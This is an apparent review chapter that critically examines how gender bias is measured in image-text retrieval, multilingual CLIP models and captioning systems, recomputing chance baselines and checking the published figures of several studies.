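Most models do well when a picture shows only one gender but poorly when a man and a woman appear together. In mixed pictures, the model must identify which person is the doctor, and only BLIP-2 does better than chance. CLIP chooses correctly for about 54% of female professionals with a male companion, but for only 19% of male professionals with a female companion.

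The retrieval task uses the 20 two-person pictures of each occupation, and the scores count the gender of the professional. CLIP, both OpenCLIP models and DeCLIP return more men on average, although they are more accurate on women in the two-person pronoun task. CLIP's results lean towards men for 15 of the 23 occupations, whereas a random ranking would return more men than women in the top ten for only about a third of occupations, because ties are common.

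The two tests can disagree because the pronoun task compares two texts for one image, while retrieval compares many images for one text. If a model generally scores captions with "her" higher, its accuracy on women in the pronoun task rises, but its ranking of images for a caption with "their" doesn't change. A model can also rank images of men higher for the neutral caption and still distinguish the gendered pronouns.

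CLIP's gap in the pronoun task may also come from choosing "their" more often for men. In a supplementary test, Hall and colleagues added "their" as a third option. For pictures of one person, CLIP chose it for about 13% of men and 1% of women. In the main test, CLIP was right about 85% of men and 99% of women, so the two percentages add up to about 100 for each gender. The same is true for pictures of two people of the same gender, where main-test accuracy and the share given "their" were 70% and 29% for men, and 88% and 12% for women. This is the pattern one would expect if "their" had also been available in the main test, although the paper describes that test as a choice between "his" and "her". If so, CLIP rarely mistook the men in these pictures for women, and its lower accuracy on them mostly reflects choices of "their".

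Caption wording also affects retrieval. When Hall and colleagues reversed the caption to "the patient and their doctor", CLIP's Bias@10 fell from 0.16 to 0.10. SLIP's Bias@5 went from 0.06 to −0.18, so its top results shifted from a slight surplus of men to a surplus of women.

### How much skew chance produces

With only 20 pictures per occupation, even a model that ignored gender would often return an uneven top five. The calculation below uses the definitions to find the expected size of that imbalance. It is not from the VisoGender paper, but its assumptions match the paper's supplement: ten men and ten women per occupation, natural logarithms and a target share of 0.5.

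If the ranking is random, the probability of m men among the top K is hypergeometric:

P(m) = C(10, m) · C(10, K − m) / C(20, K),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible top fives.

| Split in the top five | Number of ways | Probability | MaxSkew@5 | Probability × MaxSkew@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 10,800 | 0.697 | ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.182 | 0.127 |
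| 4 to 1 | 4,200 | 0.271 | ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.470 | 0.127 |
| 5 to 0 | 504 | 0.033 | ln(1.0 / 0.5) = 0.693 | 0.023 |
| Total | 15,504 | 1 | | 0.277 |

A random ranking has an expected MaxSkew@5 of 0.28. It cannot be 0, because five people cannot be divided equally between two genders. For the top ten, the probabilities of a 5–5, 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2 split are 0.344, 0.477, 0.156 and 0.022, and more extreme splits are very rare. The expected MaxSkew@10 is 0.150.

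Under random ranking, Bias@K has an expected value of 0, but its average over 23 occupations still varies by chance. The number of men, m, in a random top five has a variance of 5 × ½ × ½ × 15/19 = 0.987 and a standard deviation of 0.993. Since Bias@5 equals (2m − 5) / 5, its standard deviation is 2 × 0.993 / 5 = 0.40 for one occupation and 0.40 / √23 = 0.083 for the average of 23. For K = 10, the corresponding standard deviations are 0.23 and 0.048.

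Hall and colleagues reached nearly identical values by simulation. They relabelled a random half of each occupation's pictures as men and the other half as women, and repeated this 3,000 times. The last two rows of the table come from that simulation.

| Model | Bias@5 | Bias@10 | MaxSkew@5 | MaxSkew@10 | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
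| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| SLIP | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DeCLIP | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| FILIP | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Random labels, average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random labels, standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

CLIP's MaxSkew@5 of 0.27 is slightly below what a random ranking would produce. Its Bias@5 of 0.11 is only 1.3 standard deviations above 0, which chance could easily produce. Across the six models, every MaxSkew and NDKL score is less than two standard deviations above the random average. Hall and colleagues point out that most of their scores exceed the random average, usually by at least one standard deviation. That threshold is low, since a random ranking exceeds it about one time in six.

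The surplus of men at K = 10 is better supported. Bias@10 is more than three standard deviations above 0 for both CLIP and DeCLIP, 2.3 above for the older OpenCLIP model and 1.7 above for the newer one. SLIP and FILIP show no such surplus. All the models ranked the same 460 photographs, so a quirk of those photographs could have skewed several of their results in the same direction.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied scores that summarise how much a model's accuracy differs between groups, such as the largest gap or the average absolute deviation. Random errors in the groups' accuracies do not cancel out in these scores, because a deviation in either direction increases them. The scores are therefore too high on average, especially when the groups are small. MaxSkew has the same problem, since it rises whether chance produces a surplus of men or of women.

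Resampling the data to obtain a margin of error does not solve this. In simulations where a model was equally accurate for all of 100 groups, Lum and colleagues resampled the data and computed 95% intervals for the variance between groups. None of the intervals contained the true value of 0. Their remedy starts by subtracting the variance expected from sampling noise:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error,

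with negative results set to 0. A further correction accounts for the noise that resampling adds. With both, the intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time.

The first correction can be applied to VisoGender by treating occupations as the groups. CLIP's Bias@10 has a standard deviation of 0.22 across occupations, and chance alone would produce about 0.23, so the corrected variance is 0. CLIP leans towards men overall in these pictures, but has no detectable tendency to favour men in some jobs and women in others. Hall and colleagues also found only a slight, statistically insignificant correlation between CLIP's Bias@10 and the share of men in each US occupation, which fits this result.

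ALIGN, an encoder tested in the supplement, looks different. Its average Bias@10 is 0.06, but the standard deviation across occupations is 0.30, and its MaxSkew@10 of 0.22 is 2.7 standard deviations above the random average. Its results seem to lean male for some occupations and female for others, which the average Bias@10 alone would have hidden.

A larger pool reduces the problem. If a model picked 1,000 pictures at random from 1,500 men and 1,500 women, the expected MaxSkew@1000 would be about 0.02. Hirota and colleagues used MaxSkew@1000 on balanced sets, though they found that changes to objects and backgrounds also shift it. The drawback of a large K is that few users look at a thousand results.

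### Searches in other languages

All of these tests used English queries. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP (M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP) in ten languages. Each combines an existing image encoder with a multilingual text encoder. The researchers had the models match faces from FairFace and PATA with descriptions such as "a photo of a trustworthy person", and compared the results for men and women.

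Their "max skew" score, which is different from MaxSkew@K, is a relative gap like the one in the same researchers' study of LAION models, where 0.5 means that one group's value is 50% higher than the other's. The paper's formula calculates this gap from average similarities, but many of the published scores are above 1, which would require one group's average similarity to be more than twice the other's. The scores more likely compare how often each group received a label, as in the LAION study.

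The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart. For English crime words on FairFace, the text reports a gender gap of 2.58 for NLLB-CLIP, eleven times that of the larger CLIP model. In the detailed results, however, 2.58 is the gap between racial groups, and the gender gap is 0.07. NLLB-CLIP uses the image encoder of the smaller CLIP model, which has a gender gap of 1.19, so the multilingual version is less biased by this measure.

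CAPIVARA-CLIP does fit the claim, with a gap of 1.00 against 0.45 for the English OpenCLIP model. M-CLIP's gap of 0.87 falls between those of the larger CLIP model (0.23) and the smaller one, and the paper is inconsistent about which of the two M-CLIP builds on.

Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that languages with grammatical gender strengthen stereotypes. For NLLB-CLIP on FairFace, the gender gap for crime words is 0.30 in Spanish, 0.06 in French and 2.12 in Slovenian. In languages without grammatical gender, it is 0.59 (Persian), 0.26 (Finnish) and 0.11 (Turkish). Only Slovenian has a much larger gap than the others, and one language is not enough to separate the effect of grammar from that of translation or training data.

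A query that is gender-neutral in English may not stay neutral in translation. The Spanish version of "a photo of a dishonest person" is "una foto de una persona deshonesta". "Persona" is grammatically feminine whoever it describes, so the adjective takes a feminine ending. A model that has learned to connect such endings with women could respond to the grammar instead of the trait. The researchers used an AI model to translate their prompts and had only a few of the translations checked by translating them back into English.

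The version published in December 2025 adds SigLIP-2, a newer multilingual encoder whose training included steps to reduce bias. Al Sahili and colleagues report that it has smaller gaps for warmth and assertiveness but keeps the crime associations found in English, and that these are stronger in Xhosa, which has few captions. None of these studies has yet ranked a balanced set of images for the same neutral query in several languages, which would be the direct equivalent of the English tests.

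### Do association scores predict who appears?

Researchers can also look for bias without running a search. An embedding association test measures whether a word lies closer to images of one group than to images of another, usually with a score like Girrbach and colleagues' d(c). Such tests are quick to run on many models, but they help search developers only if the scores predict which images users will see.

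An association score and a search page can favour different genders, because the score compares average similarities while the page shows only the top-ranked images. Suppose three pictures of men have similarities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.18 to a query, and three pictures of women all have 0.24. The average is higher for women (0.24 against 0.22), so the association score favours them, but the first result is a picture of a man.

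Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested the link in two sizes of CLIP and in BLIP-2. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own gender and race, and blended faces within each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women) to reach 1,000 images per group. The queries were sentences such as "This is the word happy", built from about 20,000 words that people had rated from negative to positive.

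For each query, they computed its association with a group and that group's share of the top 500 images. They compared the two measures across all queries using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the queries in the same order. The correlation averaged 0.78, and 0.83 over all 114 comparisons, which included searches that used an image to find text and searches for pictures of objects and scenes.

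Association scores are a reasonable guide to retrieval in these models, at least for finding which words favour which group. The two measures agree partly because both use the same similarities between the same embeddings. Ghate and colleagues respond that the link is not trivial, since its strength varies between groups. When they searched BLIP-2 for portraits of a named group, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. A rank correlation also doesn't show how large the imbalance on a results page will be.

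The study is less informative about gender than its size suggests because it measured pleasant and unpleasant associations, which differed far more by race than by gender. On a standardised scale, White men scored 0.44 and White women 0.45, while Black men scored −1.31 and Black women −1.43. A test of pleasantness would show no gender bias among White people in these models, although CLIP favours men in VisoGender's searches for occupations. An association test would have to use occupations to predict who appears in a search for "engineer".

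The link may also weaken after further training. A 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues, which Ghate and colleagues cite, found no consistent relationship between association scores and biased output once developers had adapted a model to a specific task. Ghate and colleagues' own results apply to models used as released. The larger CLIP model showed a closer link than the smaller one (for White women, 0.88 against 0.78 when the model searched for words with a portrait). In their separate comparison of 131 CLIP models, stronger associations often went with better performance on standard tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A developer who chooses an encoder for its search accuracy may therefore also get stronger associations and more skewed results.

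## Captioning tests: wrong gender, omitted gender and stereotyped wording

A captioning model can call a woman a man, or mention the gender of some people but not others. It can also get everyone's gender right and still describe men and women in different words. Researchers measure these faults separately, and which model is worst often depends on the measure.

### Counting gendered words

The oldest of these measures counts how often a word occurs with each gender. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for models that label the objects and activities in a picture. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, applied it to captions by treating the 1,000 most common words as labels. For a gender a and a word w,

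b(a, w) = captions of people of gender a that contain w / all captions that contain w.

Bias amplification is the average change in b from the training captions to the model's captions. The average includes only pairs of a word and a gender in which the gender accounts for more than half of the word's uses in training. If women account for 60 of 100 training captions with "cooking" and 70 of 100 model captions with it, the change for that pair is 0.10.

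The cut-off of one half can misclassify words in COCO because images of men outnumber images of women by 2.25 to 1. A word with no link to gender would occur with men 69% of the time. Suppose that women account for 45% of the training captions with "umbrella", well above their 31% share of the images. The formula classes "umbrella" as a man's word. If women account for 50% of the model's captions with "umbrella", the formula records a fall in bias of 0.05, although the stereotype has become stronger. Wang and Russakovsky later proposed directional bias amplification, partly to correct for this imbalance.

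In 2018, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues used two simpler measures for captions. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) defines gender error as the number of words that give a person the wrong gender, and gender ratio as the number of captions with masculine words divided by the number with feminine words. The ratio can look right while individual captions are wrong, because mistaking 50 women for men and 50 men for women leaves it unchanged. Its correct value also depends on the images, so a ratio of 1 on COCO would be a sign of error.

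The 2018 study also checked whether a model was "right for the right reasons", meaning that its attention was on the person when it wrote "man" or "woman". This check requires an outline of every person and a model whose attention researchers can map onto the picture.

Gender error and gender ratio depend only on the gender words in a caption. A caption that correctly calls someone a woman counts as correct even if it adds a kitchen that is not in the picture. Hirota and colleagues point out that counting the other words only partly helps. "A woman is cooking" and "a woman is making dinner" count as two different activities, while "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" count as the same one.

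### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Hirota and colleagues proposed Leakage for Image Captioning (LIC), a measure based on the idea that unbiased captions describe men and women in the same way. If they do, nobody should be able to tell which gender a caption is about once the gendered words are removed.

The researchers took COCO images with gender labels, balanced between men and women, and collected a human caption and a model caption for each. They replaced every word on a list of gendered terms with a placeholder. People use more varied words than captioning models do, so the researchers also blanked out every word in the human captions that the model never used. They then trained one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's. They used 5,966 images for training and 662 for testing, and trained each classifier ten times because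 the result varies with its random starting point.

Each set of captions receives the score

score = (1/N) × sum of the classifier's confidence in the correct gender,

where a wrong guess adds 0. LIC is the score for the model's captions minus the score for the human ones. A positive value means that the model's captions give away more about gender than the human captions do.

The invented example below has four pictures, with PERSON in place of the gendered words.

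| Person shown | Human caption | Confidence in the correct gender | Model caption | Confidence in the correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | a PERSON chopping onions at a stove | 0.70 | a PERSON cooking in a kitchen | 0.85 |
| Woman | a PERSON repairing a bicycle | 0.40 (wrong, counts as 0) | a PERSON next to a bicycle | 0.45 (wrong, counts as 0) |
| Man | a PERSON waiting at a bus stop | 0.55 | a PERSON in a suit at a bus stop | 0.70 |
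| Man | a PERSON holding a surfboard | 0.60 | a PERSON riding a surfboard | 0.65 |
| Score | | 0.4625 | | 0.55 |

LIC is 0.55 − 0.4625 = 0.0875, or 8.75 on the researchers' scale of 100. Both classifiers guessed three of the four correctly, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no difference. A classifier that learned nothing would score 25, because it would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5.

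Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models. BLEU-4, in the last column, is a common quality score that counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same image.

| Model | Gender ratio | Gender error (%) | LIC | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 2.47 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 21.3 |
| SAT | 2.06 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.6 |
| FC | 2.07 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 30.5 |
| Att2in | 2.06 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 33.2 |
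| UpDn | 2.15 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 36.5 |
| Transformer | 2.18 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 32.3 |
| OSCAR | 2.06 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| NIC+ | 2.89 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 27.4 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 1.91 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 27.4 |

NIC made the most gender errors and had the lowest LIC, while OSCAR made the fewest and had the second-highest LIC. Equalizer, a training method meant to make the model base gendered words on the person, cut the gender error rate from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Hirota and colleagues found that the model with Equalizer tended to add words strongly associated with the gender it had named, even when the picture did not show what those words described.

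A high LIC can reflect accurate description as well as bias. If the women in a set of photographs wear dresses more often than the men, a caption that accurately mentions clothing gives a clue to gender. A poor model such as NIC may leak less because its captions have less to do with the picture. Subtracting the human score should correct for such clues, but only if people and the model mention the same kinds of detail. Across the nine models, LIC tended to rise with BLEU-4 and to fall as the model's vocabulary grew. Each relationship accounted for only about 15% of the variation, so a richer vocabulary is at best weak protection against leakage.

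LIC scores also depend on the classifier. With a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, they fell to −0.8 for NIC, 0.3 for SAT and 1.1 for Att2in. The finding that every model amplifies bias therefore does not hold for every classifier. NIC still scored lowest and Equalizer highest with all three text encoders in the study.

To find the source of the leakage, Hirota and colleagues covered parts of the images and had SAT and OSCAR caption them again. The table gives the score for each model's captions alone, where 25 is unbiased.

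| Part of the image covered | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The object most closely linked to gender | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

With both the person and the object covered, about 60% of the excess over 25 remained. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the text-generating part of the model is a major source of bias. Another explanation is that the covered picture still contains clues to gender, such as the room, the other objects or the shape of the covered area. Meister and colleagues later found such clues in images with the people masked. Hirota's experiment cannot separate the effect of these clues from the effect of what the model has learned about language.

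### Separating two directions of amplification

LIC does not indicate which way an association runs. If a model generates "a woman holding a knife", it may have produced "woman" because it detected a knife, or "knife" because it detected a woman. The distinction matters to a developer because the fixes differ. More training pictures of men with knives should help with the first problem, and more pictures of women with other objects should help with the second.

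Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, introduced DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning) to measure the two directions separately. For the effect of gender on objects, the method masks the gendered words and trains a classifier to recover the gender, as LIC does. It then multiplies the classifier's success, Q, by a ratio of frequencies:

ω = Q × P(t) / P(a),

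where P(t) is how often the object word occurs in the captions and P(a) is the share of images that show the given gender. The ratio comes from Bayes' theorem. It is meant to turn the probability of a gender given a caption into the probability of an object given a gender. For the effect of objects on gender, the method masks the object words and has the classifier recover the objects. In both cases

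DBAC = (ω for model captions − ω for human captions) / (ω for model captions + ω for human captions).

If ω is 0.50 for the model and 0.40 for people, DBAC is 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11, which the researchers report as 11 on a scale from −100 to 100.

The derivation requires the probability of the whole masked sentence, which nobody can compute. Nair and colleagues replace it with the frequency of the object word and acknowledge that this can distort the score if other words carry bias. It also makes the score depend on how often a model mentions objects. If a model names an object half as often as people do, and the classifier succeeds equally well on both sets of captions, DBAC is (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1) = −0.33. This is an apparent 33-point reduction in bias with no change in how the captions treat men and women. All 13 models in the study scored below zero in this direction, from gender to objects,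 with scores from −9 to −76, and such differences in frequency may explain some of that. In the other direction, eight of the 13 scored above zero.

Nair and colleagues describe DBAC as "the only reliable metric" for bias amplification in captions. They support the claim with three main tests.

One experiment used small sets of human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with a bed, a frisbee or an umbrella, but with different verbs. In the mildest version, 30 of the 50 captions of men with a bed used forms of "lie" or "lay" and 20 used forms of "sit", with the numbers reversed for women. In the strongest version, the split was 45 to 5. Two measures based on word counts stayed at 0.50, their value for no bias, in every version. The human-caption part of DBAC rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89. The corresponding part of LIC also stayed above 0.50 but moved unevenly, from 0.65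 to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72. This is good evidence that counting words is not enough, and it favours DBAC over LIC as a measure of how strong the bias is.

Another test used a single model, BLIP. The researchers covered more and more of each person, so that BLIP had to rely on the surroundings to name a gender. A measure of how objects affect the gender BLIP names should therefore rise as more of the person is covered. DPA is another directional measure that ignores sentence meaning.

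| Measure | Original image | Person partly covered | Person's outline covered | Whole box around the person covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAC, objects to gender | 9.98 | 17.32 | 28.75 | 33.42 |
| Directional bias amplification | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| DPA | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.63 |
| LIC | 11.26 | 8.95 | 10.78 | 0.14 |

For gender, DBAC rose as expected, but so did both of the older directional measures. For race, only DBAC rose steadily. LIC should fall when the person is hidden, because it measures how much a caption reveals about that person's gender, so its drop is not a failure. Hirota and colleagues found the same drop in 2022.

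Nair and colleagues also tested consistency by computing both scores with several text encoders and comparing the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. For gender, DBAC's coefficient was on average 84% lower than LIC's with six encoders trained from scratch, and 70% lower with four pre-trained ones. However, an average near zero inflates the coefficient. OSCAR's six LIC scores averaged −0.0006, giving a coefficient of 32.5, even though their standard deviation of 0.020 was slightly less than the 0.024 for its DBAC scores.

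Pooling each family of encoders separately also hid a larger inconsistency. For six of the 13 models (BakLLaVA, FC, Florence, LLaVA, ViT-GPT2 and NIC with Equalizer), every encoder in one family produced a positive DBAC score and every encoder in the other a negative one. The choice of encoder family therefore determines whether LLaVA's captions are rated more or less biased than human ones, which is the problem DBAC was meant to solve. The paper also reports BLIP's score for the same encoder as 9.98 in one table and −0.0998 in another, and Att2in's score also changes sign between the tables.

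DBAC measures something useful that LIC cannot, but the evidence does not show that it is the only reliable measure. A cautious user would compute both scores with encoders from both families and report only the conclusions that hold in every case.

Their study also shows that LIC is fragile. Blanking out words in the human captions that the model never uses can erase the difference between changing a tyre and changing a nappy, which makes the human captions look less biased than they are. When Nair and colleagues instead replaced each such word with the closest one in the model's vocabulary, the human score rose by about 3 to 4 points on average, which lowers LIC by the same amount. This is a substantial change, since published LIC values range from 3.7 to 11.8. In their own run, with a different sample of COCO, OSCAR's LIC was −0.9, compared with 9.2 in the original study.

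### Errors and omissions in newer models

The models in the LIC study predate the current generation of generative models, which make fewer gross errors. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six of these newer models, all with public weights, on a set of tasks called VL-BICLE.

The main score is the error-rate gap, the percentage of errors on images of men minus the percentage on images of women. A negative gap means a higher error rate on images of women. A caption counts as an error if it uses a word for the wrong gender or mentions both genders when the picture shows one person. In the pronoun tasks, the models choose between "his" and "her" for VisoGender's pictures. DCI is a small collection of photographs with detailed human captions.

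| Model | Pronoun, one person | Pronoun, two people | COCO captions | DCI captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.90 | −8.89 | −0.94 | 0.84 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.54 | −45.36 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| Idefics3-8B | −1.45 | −8.10 | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 13.04 | 35.91 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −4.35 | −3.36 | 0.00 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.90 | 3.64 | 0.19 | −0.84 |

Phi-3.5-Vision looks almost unbiased on COCO, with a gap of −0.09, but it makes far more errors on men in the pronoun tasks. MiniCPM has the same gap on COCO and a very large one in the opposite direction on pronouns. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a single dataset or task is a poor basis for judging a model.

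The pronoun and caption results are compatible. The pronoun score compares "his" with "her" even if the model gives "their" a higher probability than either, so it detects a bias toward one pronoun that might never appear in the model's output. In a caption, the model can avoid the choice by writing "person".

Many of the gaps are also too small to interpret. The COCO test has 1,065 images of each gender, so one caption changes the gap by 0.09 points, and Phi's gap of −0.09 equals a single wrong caption. DCI has only 119 images of each gender, so one caption changes the gap by 0.84 points. Xiang and colleagues report that three models reverse direction between COCO and DCI, but in each case the DCI gap equals one caption. The clear results are the large pronoun gaps of MiniCPM and Phi and the COCO captioning gap of Idefics3, which was wrong about 19 women and 1 man.

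The COCO images are also easy. Xiang and colleagues kept only pictures showing a single person for which the human captions agreed on a gender and matched the annotators' label. This makes the labels reliable but removes the unclear pictures, in which a model is most likely to guess from the surroundings.

The scoring rule counts a caption that names no gender as correct, which is reasonable for a single caption but can hide a bias across many. Suppose a model captions 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women and names the wrong gender in 20 captions from each group, so the gap in error rates is zero. If it named a gender for 900 of the men but only 200 of the women, then the gender it named was wrong about 2% of the time for men and 10% of the time for women.

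For this reason the study also reports the reveal rate, the share of captions that name a gender. The table shows both measures for five of the models on COCO.

| Model | Names a gender, images of men (%) | Names a gender, images of women (%) | Wrong, men (%) | Wrong, women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.4 | 93.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.6 | 82.7 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Idefics3-8B | 65.0 | 81.6 | 0.09 | 1.78 |
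| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.0 | 60.4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 22.9 | 19.2 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Phi named a gender in only 21% of its captions, so its tiny gap is based on about 450 captions. The test doesn't show which gender the model would have named in the other 1,680.

Phi names gender more often when the prompt includes examples. Before each test picture, Xiang and colleagues showed it eight pictures, four of men and four of women, with captions that named a gender. Phi then named a gender 90% of the time, and its error rate rose to 0.88% for men and 1.63% for women. The gap of −0.75 percentage points is still small, but it is eight times the original gap. The examples also halved the length of Phi's captions, so naming gender more often may not be the only cause of these increases.

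Omission rates also differ by gender. Four of the five models in the table named a gender more often for women than for men, by 4 to 17 percentage points. On DCI, Idefics3 named a gender for 45% of women and 18% of men. The models may treat men as the default, or they may recognise women more confidently in these pictures, and the reveal rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. An error-rate gap does not measure this difference, because neutral captions count as correct.

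Longer captions do not necessarily mention gender more often. When asked for one sentence, Phi wrote 21 words on average and Idefics3 wrote 17, but Idefics3 named a gender more than three times as often. Longer captions do leave more room for stereotyped detail, which neither the error rate nor the reveal rate measures. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hirota and others on enriching captions with generative models as evidence that these models worsen gender bias in later uses. A leakage score such as LIC would be the natural way to check this in the six newer models, but VL-BICLE does not include one.

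### How examples in the prompt shift the result

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. Xiang and colleagues used such examples to test how stable models' bias is. They gave the models up to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of both or a random selection, and repeated each test with five different sets of examples.

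The gender of the people in the examples had a very large effect on pronoun choice. Eight examples of women moved MiniCPM's gap on single-person pictures from −27.5 to 27.2, so a model that had been much worse on women became worse on men by about the same amount. In two-person pictures, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women. Phi chose the wrong pronoun for 67.5% of men after examples of women and for 9.4% after examples of men.

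Simple copying probably explains part of the result. Every example included the pronoun, as in "The nurse and her patient", so eight examples of women showed the model the word "her" eight times in the position it had to fill. The result shows how easily a prompt can override a model's leaning, but it is weaker evidence that the model's associations between gender and occupations have changed.

Captions changed much less. After eight examples of women, MiniCPM's gap on COCO was −0.15, almost the same as its original −0.09. Phi was the most sensitive model, with a gap of −1.88 after examples of men and 2.14 after examples of women. When the models answered questions about a picture, such as whether the person was sitting or standing, the gender of the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues infer that gendered examples affect bias only when the answer contains gendered words.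 They tested three models on questions with short factual answers, so the conclusion may not extend to open questions about a person's character or job.

Developers often select examples automatically by choosing the pictures most similar to the new one. Xiang and colleagues tried this with a pool of 538 images of men and 267 of women. With eight such examples, Phi's gap was −2.25 or −2.35, depending on the selection method, which is at least as far from zero as with examples of men only. A balanced pool reduced the gap to −1.50 and −1.31. Some gap remained because selection by similarity can still produce more men than women for a given picture.

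### Bias in the scores for caption quality

A developer who checked only caption quality would have missed all of these shifts. In the VL-BICLE tests, average CLIPScores were between 25 and 35, and changing how the examples were chosen changed a model's average by at most 0.67 points when the number of examples and the set of images stayed the same. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches an image, without comparing it to a human caption, so it can inherit CLIP's gender associations.

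Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested this on 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image had two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". They measured how often CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher, and called a concept biased if this accuracy differed significantly between images of men and images of women.

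By this test, 55% of the concepts were biased, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the significance level used. CLIPScore was more accurate on women for "washing", "necklace" and "makeup artist", and more accurate on men for "praying", "miner" and "basketball". Many of the errors follow familiar stereotypes. For example, a photograph of a man washing something may get a higher score with a caption that calls him a woman.

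Older quality scores such as BLEU-4 and CIDEr count the words a caption shares with human captions of the same image. Qiu and colleagues found no biased concepts under these scores, but the test's design guaranteed that result. Each reference caption was a template that named the correct gender, so the correct caption always shared one more word with it than the wrong-gender caption did. People who write captions sometimes guess a person's gender from the surroundings, so with human captions as references, a word-counting score could reward a model for making the same guess.

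The choice of score matters because developers use scores to compare models. Qiu and colleagues took the captions of FIBER, a captioning model that got the gender wrong in 6.3% of them, and made a corrected version by swapping "man" and "woman" where needed. CLIPScore was higher for the uncorrected captions in 53.7% of cases, but for images chosen by object it was higher for the corrected captions 60.3% of the time. The average was identical for both versions, so CLIPScore did not strongly favour the biased captions overall, but correcting them did not raise it either. On COCO, the same kind of correction raised CIDEr from 132.2 to 147.0 and left CLIPScore almost unchanged, at 76.3 before and 76.2 after.

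A biased score can do more damage when it is used as a training target. Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With CLIPScore as the reward, gender errors on their own images rose from 6.3% to 6.8%, and the share of concepts on which FIBER's errors differed by gender rose from 58.6% to 61.3%. The table shows the effects of different rewards on COCO.

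| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4 |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6 |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2 |
| CLIPScore plus CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3 |

The paper describes the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% as significant, but the 95% intervals largely overlap (0.92 to 1.88 and 1.12 to 2.08). The increase on the researchers' own images is better supported because the intervals do not overlap, but it is only half a percentage point.

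Avoiding CLIPScore altogether has a drawback, because in one comparison it agreed with human ratings of captions better than CIDEr did (a correlation of 51.5 against 43.9, on a scale of 100). Berger and colleagues surveyed 314 papers on captioning and found that most relied on five scores that compare captions with human references, and that all five agreed only weakly with human ratings. Only five of the 71 automatic measures they list deal with bias.

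Qiu and colleagues recommend adding CLIPScore and CIDEr. The sum agreed with human ratings better than either score alone (53.8), and none of the concepts in their test was biased under it. The finding of no bias depends on the same templates, which always named the correct gender. The combined score also needs human captions for every image, so it cannot replace CLIPScore for images without them, and any gender stereotypes in those captions carry over into the score.

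## Counterfactual tests: the same scene with a man or a woman

Photographs of men and women differ in more than gender. In COCO, men appear more often in sports scenes and women more often in kitchens, so a model that treats the two groups differently may be reacting to the setting. A counterfactual test tries to rule this out by using counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of images meant to differ only in the gender of the person shown. If nothing else differs and the model receives the same text with both images, any consistent difference in its output must come from gender.

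### Matched individuals and group averages

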